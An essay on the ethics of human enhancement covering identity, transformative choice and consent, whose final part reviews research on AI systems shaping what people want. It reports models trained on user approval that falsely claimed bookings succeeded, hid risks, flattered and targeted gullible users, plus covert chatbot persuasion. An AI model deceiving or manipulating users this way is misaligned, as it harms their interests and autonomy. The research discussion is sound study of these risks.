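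Delio also makes Leo's view of human nature sound more static than it is. He writes that God calls people beyond the boundaries of their own nature, and the essence he wants to protect is a capacity that many kinds of body might have. They still disagree about how God works. Leo thinks God completes humanity through grace, which comes from beyond it, while Delio thinks God works from within evolution, perhaps partly through technology. Their disagreement shows that Christian premises do not lead to a single view of enhancement.

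### Vallor on "superhuman" machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, also fears that people are losing sight of what matters about being human. Her argument concerns the word "superhuman" and doesn't rely on religion or a species essence. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

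She reasons that being human includes feeling joy and fear, caring about others and understanding one's place in the world. A machine that calculates faster than any person has more of one human ability but, in her view, none of these qualities. Calling it superhuman implies that these qualities do not count. People who get used to speaking this way may come to see themselves as slow machines and give up decisions they ought to make themselves.

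Defenders of the word "superhuman" can say they mean only superior performance. Nobody thinks less of human beings because a program is superhuman at chess. Another reply, which appears in excerpts from the essay on the website Naavi, is that if the brain is a machine, a silicon machine should be able to perform the same computations. This challenges her belief, which philosophers still dispute, that AI lacks a mind, but it does not answer her complaint about language, because a measure of performance would leave out joy and fear even if a machine had them.

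AI systems can do far more than they could when Vallor wrote the essay, but her complaint is more relevant now because people use the word more often. She also criticises OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition leaves out what a father does when he comforts a frightened child at night. In 2025 she compared "general intelligence" to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, replies that the term belongs to economics. That may make the term defensible, but it partly concedes her point, because an economic measure covers only part of a human life.

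It is hard to show that a word causes harm, and Vallor's essay is more an interpretation than a test. The effect on institutions would be easier to observe. A review in Comment quotes her warning that some uses of AI "disable the humane virtues" because people assume an efficient society can do without them, and gives the example of agencies replacing human care with cheaper digital substitutes. Leo makes a similar point without relying on theology, writing that when people make intelligence the measure of everything, it overshadows affection, commitment and relationships.

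The same mistake could distort enhancement. Embryo-screening companies can give parents a predicted IQ, but kindness is much harder to score, so parents may give intelligence more weight than they would on reflection. Transhumanists can accept Vallor's point as a criticism of how people choose enhancements. Bostrom's definition of a posthuman already includes both emotional and cognitive capacities, so they can look for improvements in both.

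### Value, weight and the right to give it up

People who say that human nature deserves protection may mean that it has value, that its value outweighs other goods, or that nobody may trade away even their own. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

At least some of human nature is valuable, including the ability to love particular people and to feel sorry for a stranger. Leo and Vallor give good reasons to notice such things before changing them. Buchanan argues that not everything humans have inherited is valuable, so a person can treasure human affection without wanting to preserve dementia.

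Whether the value of human nature outweighs other goods depends on the case. Imagine a treatment that reliably prevented dementia but made grief slightly less intense. Many people would accept it, even if they thought grief was an important part of love. If the treatment abolished grief altogether, many of the same people would refuse. They would value human nature in both cases, but their decision would depend on the size of the loss. Kass, Fukuyama, Habermas and Sandel all identify things that people might lose, but none shows that these losses would always outweigh the gains.

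The claim that nobody may trade away their human nature needs a different kind of argument, because competent adults may usually give up valuable things, as when they donate a kidney or take a vow of silence. Slavery is the classic exception. John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that entitled them to choose. An enhancement that left someone permanently unable to question their employer's orders would be wrong for the same reason, but one that added fifty years of healthy life would not be, because the person could go on making choices.

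Habermas and Sandel write mainly about what parents do to children, so they offer little support for limiting what adults do to themselves. Fukuyama offers more, because a change that endangered everyone's equal rights would affect other people too, but he has to show that the danger is real. The commission gives the most direct support by describing human dignity as a gift that becomes a "non-transferable task", which implies that people are not free to hand it over or abandon it. Believers can live by this and refuse enhancement for themselves, but it is a much weaker reason for a law that also binds people who do not share their faith.

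If the commission is wrong, adults may alter their own nature, but this gives no one else the right to alter it without their consent. Similarly, a woman may give away her kidney, but a surgeon who takes it without asking wrongs her, even if the operation saves a life.

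## Whether a person could survive or rationally choose radical enhancement

An adult who is free to alter her own nature still has two reasons to hesitate before a radical enhancement. She might not survive it, because the resulting being might be someone else. Even if she survived, she might be unable to judge beforehand whether the new life would suit her, since it would be unlike anything she had known and would change what she wanted.

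### Three accounts of survival

People sometimes say that a friend came back from a war "a different person". They mean that his character has changed, and nobody thinks a stranger has taken his place. Philosophers who study personal identity want to know when a stranger really would have taken his place. Three accounts are especially relevant to enhancement:

- *Bodily accounts.* A person survives as long as her living body does, or at least her brain.
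- *Psychological-continuity accounts.* A person survives as long as her memories, beliefs, plans and character form an unbroken chain. A woman of 80 may have forgotten being eight, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being eight.
- *Parfit's account.* The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity is not what people have reason to care about. What matters is that someone in the future has enough psychological links to the person now, whatever causes those links.

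Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time, over several years, with electronic parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. By the end, none of her original neurons remain, but her memories and character are intact. On the psychological account she has survived, and on Parfit's she has kept everything that matters in survival. On a bodily account she has died because her brain is gone, although nobody could identify which neuron's removal killed her.

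Natural neurons also replace their molecules over time. A bodily theorist can answer that a neuron stays alive throughout, whereas the surgeons' replacements were never alive. This doesn't settle whether the patient survives at the halfway stage, when half her brain is living tissue. Parfit thought that in such cases, once we know how much of her brain and mind remain, there may be no further fact about whether she has survived.

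The accounts differ more sharply on brain emulation, which aims to copy a scanned brain. If the scan does no damage, the woman gets off the table, and a computer in the next room starts running a mind with all her memories. On a bodily account, the copy is a new person, and the woman would have died if the scan had destroyed her brain.

The psychological account has a logical problem. Both the woman and the copy continue her earlier mind, so both seem to be her. But if both are her, they must be identical to each other, and they are not, since only one of them can catch a cold. Some defenders add a rule that a person survives only if exactly one future being continues her mind. She would then survive a destructive scan that produced one copy but not one that produced two by mistake, and it is odd that her survival could depend on whether a second copy was made.

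Parfit avoided this by denying that identity is so important. If two copies were made, each would have the same links to her that a single copy would have, so making the second could not turn an outcome as good as survival into one as bad as death. On his account, a destructive scan would be about as good as ordinary survival, provided the copy had a mind.

These procedures change only what the brain is made of. Enhancement would also change the mind, and the bodily account can then be more permissive than Parfit's. A man who took a drug that replaced most of his memories and character would survive on the bodily account, but on Parfit's the drug might preserve little of what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Parfit's story of a young Russian aristocrat with socialist ideals who is due to inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will corrupt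 him, and asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals.

### Schneider's warning about merging with AI

The American philosopher Susan Schneider applies these problems to the popular idea that people should merge with AI. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus, she warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly "end their life in the process". If electronic parts cannot support consciousness, someone who replaced enough of their brain with them would go on talking and working but feel nothing. Even if the enhanced being were conscious, it might not be the same person.

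Schneider's main target is patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in her brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading advocate of merging with machines, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider argues against this view with the plot of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan he is horrified to find himself still lying in the machine, as ill as before, while the android takes over his legal identity. The android has his pattern, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

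A follower of Parfit would say that Jake should feel largely consoled, because someone will carry on his plans and remember his life. Few readers would feel that way in his position, which is some evidence that people care about more than psychological links. But Parfit admitted that his view was hard to believe, and he thought people would fear death less if they accepted it.

Patternists could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Schneider points out that this would let Jake remain the same person but rule out uploading, since the android is created somewhere else. The requirement would still allow neurons to be replaced one by one inside the same skull. Her duplication argument is therefore much stronger against copying than against gradual replacement, where the remaining doubts concern consciousness and the bodily account of identity.

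Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that a person cannot be a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while people exist in time and make things happen. A defender of Merge can reply that a person is a running program, which is a concrete process. But then running the same program on another machine seems to create a second process, so the customer loses her reason to think she will be the one in the cloud.

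Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about what a person is, and provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancements to implants that replace brain tissue. This advice is sensible for a healthy person. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a bodily account is right, she should treat Merge as an operation with at least a 20% risk of death. The advice is less compelling for Jake, who has much less to lose. It also gives little reason to avoid a drug or gene therapy that leaves the brain in place.

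### Choosing a life one cannot yet know

Even someone who was sure of surviving radical enhancement would have to decide whether she wanted the result. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, compares such decisions to an offer from Dracula to make someone a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they say nobody can understand the attraction beforehand, and their delight might itself be a result of becoming vampires.

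The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes her core preferences. Someone who had never seen colour, for example, could learn what red looks like only by seeing it. Paul's main real-life example of a transformative experience is having a first child. A radical enhancement of the mind would probably meet both conditions.

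Suppose a novelist can have a procedure with a 90% chance of giving her a mind far beyond any human's and a 10% chance of leaving her as she is. She loves fiction and her husband's jokes. With the new mind she would find both as simple as nursery rhymes, and would care mostly about mathematics that no human can follow. Her two sets of preferences rank the two lives like this, on a scale from 0 to 100:

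| | Present life | Enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 70 | 40 |
| Preferences after enhancement | 10 | 90 |

In standard decision theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. For the procedure, this gives:

by her present preferences: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43, which is less than 70

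by her later preferences: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, which is more than 10

Suppose a person should refuse radical enhancement according to her current preferences but accept it according to the preferences she would have afterwards. Expected utility theory ranks options for a given set of preferences, but it has no rule for choosing the set. Better forecasts would not help, because the conflict remains even if the procedure is certain to work. Asking which choice she would regret would not help either, since she would be glad of whichever one she made.

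The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's different selves. If the novelist gives her present preferences a weight of w and her later ones 1 − w, she should accept when:

43w + 82(1 − w) > 70w + 10(1 − w)

This holds whenever w is below about 0.73, so she should accept if she weights both selves equally. But she has no obvious way to choose w. She also has to assume that a point on one self's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's. Doubling both of the later self's scores would leave that self's preferences unchanged but raise the threshold to about 0.84. Paul adds that the method treats a person's future self like a third party whose interests she must balance against her own.

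Paul also doubts that the novelist could fill in the table without knowing what the enhanced life would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three critics reply with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys it, though nobody can describe what they saw, so it is reasonable to look. Similarly, if every enhanced person turned out to be happy, the novelist could expect to be happy too. That would help with the second row of the table but not much with the first, because she now cares about her books and her marriage as well as her future contentment.

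Paul suggests choosing instead by asking whether one wants to discover who one would become. This suits a curious person with few ties. *Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's proposal overlooks moral reasons and the commitments that already make someone who she is. If the novelist had a small daughter whom she might stop loving, curiosity would be a poor reason to go ahead.

### Agar's case for judging by human values

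Nicholas Agar, whose doubts about radical enhancement Bostrom tried to answer, thinks people should use the first row of the table. He once defended enhancement. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), he argued that parents should be free to enhance their children if this widened the children's choice of life plans (Bronstein, *Book review*, 2010). Six years later, in *Humanity's End*, he warned that the most dramatic ways of boosting intelligence could kill the person and that greatly extended lives could lack experiences people value highly.

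Much of Agar's book relies on species-relativism, which he defines as the view that experiences "properly valued by members of one species may lack value" for members of another (quoted in Blackford, 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). A human could be right to love Jane Austen and a posthuman equally right to find her dull. Agar therefore argues that humans should judge enhancements by human values, and he thinks radical ones would take away too much of what people care about. James Hughes reused this argument against machine minds in 2026.

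Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) is more favorable to enhancement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) describes the book as an attempt at a middle ground between bioconservatism and transhumanism. Agar approves of raising abilities to levels within or near the present human range, but not far beyond it. He argues that bigger gains are not always better by human standards, because people value achievements partly for what achieving them involves. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that ability on a brain chip might win every game, but would miss the years of learning that made Kasparov's skill worth having.

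In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar adds that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman, or indeed a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it unwise for him to become either. He also responds to Bostrom's comparison with growing up, noting that most children want to grow up and that their adult selves will be better judges of what is good for them. He accepts that an adult who expects radical enhancement should defer to her future self in the same way, but argues that an adult who does not expect it has no such future self to defer to.

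This reply does not help the novelist much, because she is still trying to decide whether she will have an enhanced self. She should defer to a judge who approves if she plans to accept, but she can ignore that judge if she plans to refuse, so the reply supports whichever plan she already has.

Judging by present values protects bad values as well as good ones. The Notre Dame reviewer compares Agar's fears to those of white segregationists in the American South, who saw racial integration as a threat to everything they valued. Agar can reply that he is discussing what is good for the chooser, not what is right. Still, someone who doubts her own values has a reason to give them less weight.

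### Blackford's case for small steps

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher who is sympathetic to radical enhancement, thinks species-relativism adds little to Agar's argument. Humans everywhere value the safety of their communities and love their children, but beyond such basics their values differ widely. People may also share a natural resentment of human limits such as frailty and forgetting, in which case human values could favour radical enhancement. Blackford sees no reason to think that having human values includes wanting to remain human.

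He thinks the problem of transformation is more serious, but points out that people often make transformative choices, such as joining the army, training as doctors or having children. They manage because their present values already include some openness to change, even change in those values. So if the novelist wants to grow in ways she cannot foresee, that wish is one of her present preferences and should raise the 40 in the first row of the table.

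Blackford concedes that radical enhancement differs from medical school in one important respect. A student can watch doctors at work and ask them about their lives, but nobody has yet been radically enhanced. He compares the choice to setting off on an open-ended, high-risk adventure, so he thinks people should move through moderate enhancement first, pausing regularly to take stock. He also warns against changes that would weaken the spontaneous empathy on which cooperation depends.

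Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, considers gradual enhancement across generations. If each generation raised its healthy lifespan by 10%, the eighth would live more than twice as long as people do now, although no generation would live much longer than its parents. Agar's letter contains the objection that dementia is no less bad when it arrives gradually. The comparison is only partly fair, since someone in the early stages of dementia can usually tell that she is losing something, while a moderately enhanced person might be pleased with each step. But the enhanced person would judge the later steps with values that the earlier ones had already altered. Her approval of each step therefore doesn't show that she would have approved of the total change at the start.

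Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, is more pessimistic than Agar or Blackford, concluding that it is "close to impossible" to assess whether a posthuman future would be ethically desirable. If he is right, neither confident praise nor confident condemnation of posthuman lives is justified. His conclusion is plausible for beings whose interests no human could understand, but less so for people who are posthuman only in healthspan, because someone who stayed vigorous until 150 could lead a life made up mostly of things people already know how to judge. Blackford likewise finds it perverse to complain that people would be worse off without physical and mental decline.

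### What a person can consent to

To give informed consent, a patient must understand the procedure but need not know how the result will feel. An adult who has been deaf since birth can validly consent to a cochlear implant without knowing what sound is like. The same should apply to an implant that let people sense infrared light, if patients could learn what it did, how often it failed and whether surgeons could remove it.

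An enhancement is much harder to understand when it would change the values a person uses to judge it. The novelist can understand that she is taking a gamble, and people already volunteer for first trials of drugs with unknown effects. Her doctors would have to tell her plainly that they do not know whether she will still love her husband. She could then consent to the gamble, but she could not give informed consent to the particular life that follows, because neither she nor they can describe it. With Merge, the consent form would also have to warn that she might die, and that whether she does depends on an unsolved philosophical problem.

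These limits don't automatically justify stopping her. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others freely choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That is a good reason to respect a competent adult's risky choice, but a weaker one when small children depend on her.

Reversibility helps if the patient can decide after returning to her original state. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, is a comparable real case. Some patients feel unlike themselves afterwards, and Brennan reports that researchers have recommended psychological support before and after surgery. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic and unable to make his own decisions. They switched it off and asked him what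 he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He had experienced both conditions and was competent when he decided, so he could compare them.

A person might not be able to test a radical enhancement before committing to it. If a novelist could reverse the procedure only by asking, her enhanced self would prefer the new life to the old by 90 to 10 and would never ask. Her doctors could agree beforehand to switch the enhancement off after a month, whatever she said. But they would be overriding a competent person who might understand the choice better than they did, and afterwards she might be unable to make sense of what she remembered.

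Staged change gives people more chances to stop while they still hold most of their original values. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought this was a reasonable way to approach life's biggest decisions, as when a couple live together before marrying. It works best when each stage is small, reversible and long enough to reveal its effects. In Brennan's version, however, some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood to keep each person's change moderate, so parents would have to choose them for children who could not consent.

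Testimony from enhanced people would supply what Blackford thinks is missing. It would be useful on matters that others can check, such as pain, side effects and whether marriages lasted, but less useful on whether the change was worthwhile, since the treatment itself might make people approve of it. Volunteers could reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what they most wanted to keep, so that they and their families could later check whether they had kept it. Testimony would be worthless on the question of survival, because a perfect copy of Jake would sincerely report that he had survived the scan whether or not Jake had.

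Agar expects that few healthy, well-off people would risk their lives in early trials of radical life extension, so researchers would end up paying poor and desperate people to take part. The Notre Dame reviewer calls this prediction speculative but agrees that such trials would be immoral. The volunteers might understand the risks as well as anyone could, but their poverty would make it doubtful that they had agreed freely.

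## How AI systems can change what people want

Preference shaping means changing what people want, either on purpose or as a by-product of pursuing a goal. An AI system could do this without anyone planning it. A system with the goal of satisfying people could change their preferences to match what it provides, and training may favour this if it is easier than meeting the preferences they already have. A novelist deciding whether to enhance her mind knows that her preferences may change, and she can refuse. An AI system could change people's preferences without giving them that choice.

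### From pleasure centres to recommender systems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with the goal of making people happy. Its designers have health, friendship and interesting work in mind. The machine instead implants electrodes in people's brains to stimulate their pleasure centres. It might understand that the designers would be horrified, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the designers intended. The electrodes are also far more efficient, since one procedure works on everybody, while friendships would have to be arranged separately for each person.

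Bostrom also considers the goal of making people smile, which a machine could achieve by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. Simple corrections do not help much, because a machine forbidden to touch the facial muscles could instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains through electrodes. Later work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others suggests that much of this stimulation produces wanting rather than enjoyment. A machine whose success was measured by how eagerly people asked for more stimulation could therefore leave them with a permanent craving and little happiness.

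Bostrom's example assumes an enormously powerful machine that takes its goal literally. Today's language models can interpret "make people happy" sensibly, and developers don't train them on a single sentence. But developers train systems on things they can measure, such as clicks and approval ratings, and people can change in ways that raise those numbers.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A social media company trains a recommender system to choose posts that users will click on. The system can do this by learning what each user likes, but Russell points out that it can also make users more predictable, so that their clicks are easier to get. He suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable than moderates, in which case the system would get more clicks by making users more extreme. It could do this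 without any concept of politics, just by learning that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks later.

This argument is about what the training rewards, and it is harder to show that real recommenders have changed people in this way. During the 2020 US election, researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed. This is evidence against large, quick effects, but three months without the algorithm might not undo any effects of years with it.

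### Whose preferences score the outcome

Russell later helped to express the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). AI systems are usually trained with a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. The paper replaces this with a rule that depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action the system takes can change both the world and θ. A person may score an action highly in state θ but badly in state θ′. If one plan is best by every θ the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise, someone must decide which states' scores count before any plan can be called best.

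A small example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a woman likes documentaries and watches one video on each of two evenings. A recommender could show her a documentary both times, and she would rate each 0.6 out of 1. Or it could start with a documentary full of angry commentary, which she would rate only 0.4 but which would give her a taste for outrage, and then show her pure outrage on the second evening. She would rate the second video 1.0 with her new tastes, but 0.1 with her old ones. Looking back with her new tastes, she would also raise her rating of the first video from 0.4 to 0.7.

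| Preferences that score the plan | Serve her present tastes | Alter her tastes first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (held at the start) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Current (held at each step) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 |
| Final (held at the end) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 |

Scoring plans by the user's preferences at each moment favours changing her tastes. Recommenders score this way by default, because each click reflects her preferences when she clicks. Judged by her original tastes, the winning plan is worth less than half as much as the losing one, even though the rule seems to respect her by always following her current preferences.

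Altering her tastes becomes more advantageous over time. Over *n* evenings, serving her present tastes scores 0.6*n*, while altering them scores 0.4 + 1.0 × (*n* − 1). Serving them is ahead by 0.6 to 0.4 after one evening, but altering them is ahead by 29.4 to 18 after thirty. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once and permanently. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average score after it is higher than the best average without it.

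Developers could respond by building systems that plan only one step ahead, which would protect the woman in the example. But such systems would still have reason to use some harmful influence, because it brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today but gradually teaches people to distrust the site, and only a system that planned further ahead would account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason, but longer planning also makes slow manipulation worthwhile.

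Scoring by final preferences has some appeal, because people often judge a change best after living through it. A boy who hated practising the piano may be grateful at 30. But this rule is even more permissive than scoring by current preferences, because the altered person also approves of the steps that altered her. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, which he dislikes at first and likes afterwards. Scored by his current preferences, the system needs three steps before the change raises its score. Scored by his final preferences, it needs only one. The paper compares this rule to the standard method of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. By then, flattery or a convenient omission may already have affected the rating.

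In the table, scoring by initial preferences gives the answer most people would want, 1.2 against 0.5. This method resembles Agar's advice to judge enhancements by the values one already has, and it has a similar weakness. If the system had first learned the woman's tastes when she was already hooked on outrage, it would keep supplying outrage and try to revive her taste for it if she grew tired of it. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's views while he was unwell might encourage the habits of thought he had sought therapy to change.

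Scoring a system by people's initial preferences does not guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system scored only on his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The paper compares eight rules and finds that each either permits bad influence or forbids too much. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing. Another rule relies on one privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have with fuller knowledge, but someone has to choose that set.

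The numbers also do not show whether a change is bad. The table would be the same if it described music lessons instead of angry videos. A girl might rate her first lesson at 0.4, come to love the violin, and later give 1.0 to a difficult concert that would once have bored her. Most people would say her teacher had done well. Whether a change is bad must therefore depend partly on how it comes about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets round their judgment by deceiving them. This distinction is useful but incomplete, because the outrage videos might contain neither false statements nor reasons.

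### Training on users' approval

The formal model assumes that a system can find a strategy for influencing people and that people will respond. The first assumption has some experimental support. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

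The model began with safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four kinds of conversation:

- *Booking travel.* The booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. The model learned to tell them that it had made the booking.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
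- *Therapy.* Users wanted approval for things such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, including extreme ones.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips.

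These results are now dated, and they came from small models that nobody tested on real people. A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

In three of the four tasks, the model told people what they already wanted to hear, which is different from changing what they want. The advice task comes closest to preference shaping, because those users had not made up their minds. Even there, the researchers had built in a reward for harmful advice.

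*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often people let an AI assistant decide for them. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, and the study used Claude itself to classify the conversations. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time.

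Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk was greatest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude whether a partner was "toxic" and accepted its verdict. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them without changing a word.

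The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% a user had done something they apparently regretted, such as sending one of those messages. Some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly shifted away from their own values. Such a shift would be the closest of these harms to preference shaping, but the method could hardly have detected one, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and a person whose values had changed might see nothing to complain about.

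Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Real users therefore seem to create the same incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulation, although people who like being told what to do may simply want to defer. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify why.

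### How far AI can move opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much AI can change people's minds. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

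The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

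The conversations also changed people's behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A person who gives 20 pence more after an appeal but later returns to her usual choice probably hasn't become more generous.

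All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an assistant argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to build their trust in it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the normal version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

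Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate includes zero, but the covert effect was barely statistically significant on a more sensitive scale that combined three questions. On that scale, it was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

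This is partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to encourage talk about the economy. The persuasion was also weak when it did occur, since a sentence or two about basic income in the middle of a budgeting question does little to change someone's mind. Among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of an open conversation.

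Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's provider, because people exposed to it were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds but would be easier to catch. But Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train the model to persuade. They also tested just one policy for two months, so a more determined company might achieve more.

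Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the striking results from persuasion studies have not shown up in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. The covert experiment helps explain why, but it is less reassuring about the future. As people take more of their personal decisions to an AI assistant, they will themselves start the conversations in which it is most persuasive.

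The persuasion experiments and the training experiment also test different halves of the original argument. Hackenburg and Velez and their colleagues told an AI what to argue, and real people responded. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned harmful strategies without instructions, but its users were simulated. None of these studies shows a system that learned through training to improve its performance by changing real people's lasting preferences, and then changed them.

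### Skills after working with AI

People may also change because they stop practising something. The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies done without it in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% to 22%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance. The Polish study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures, and compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

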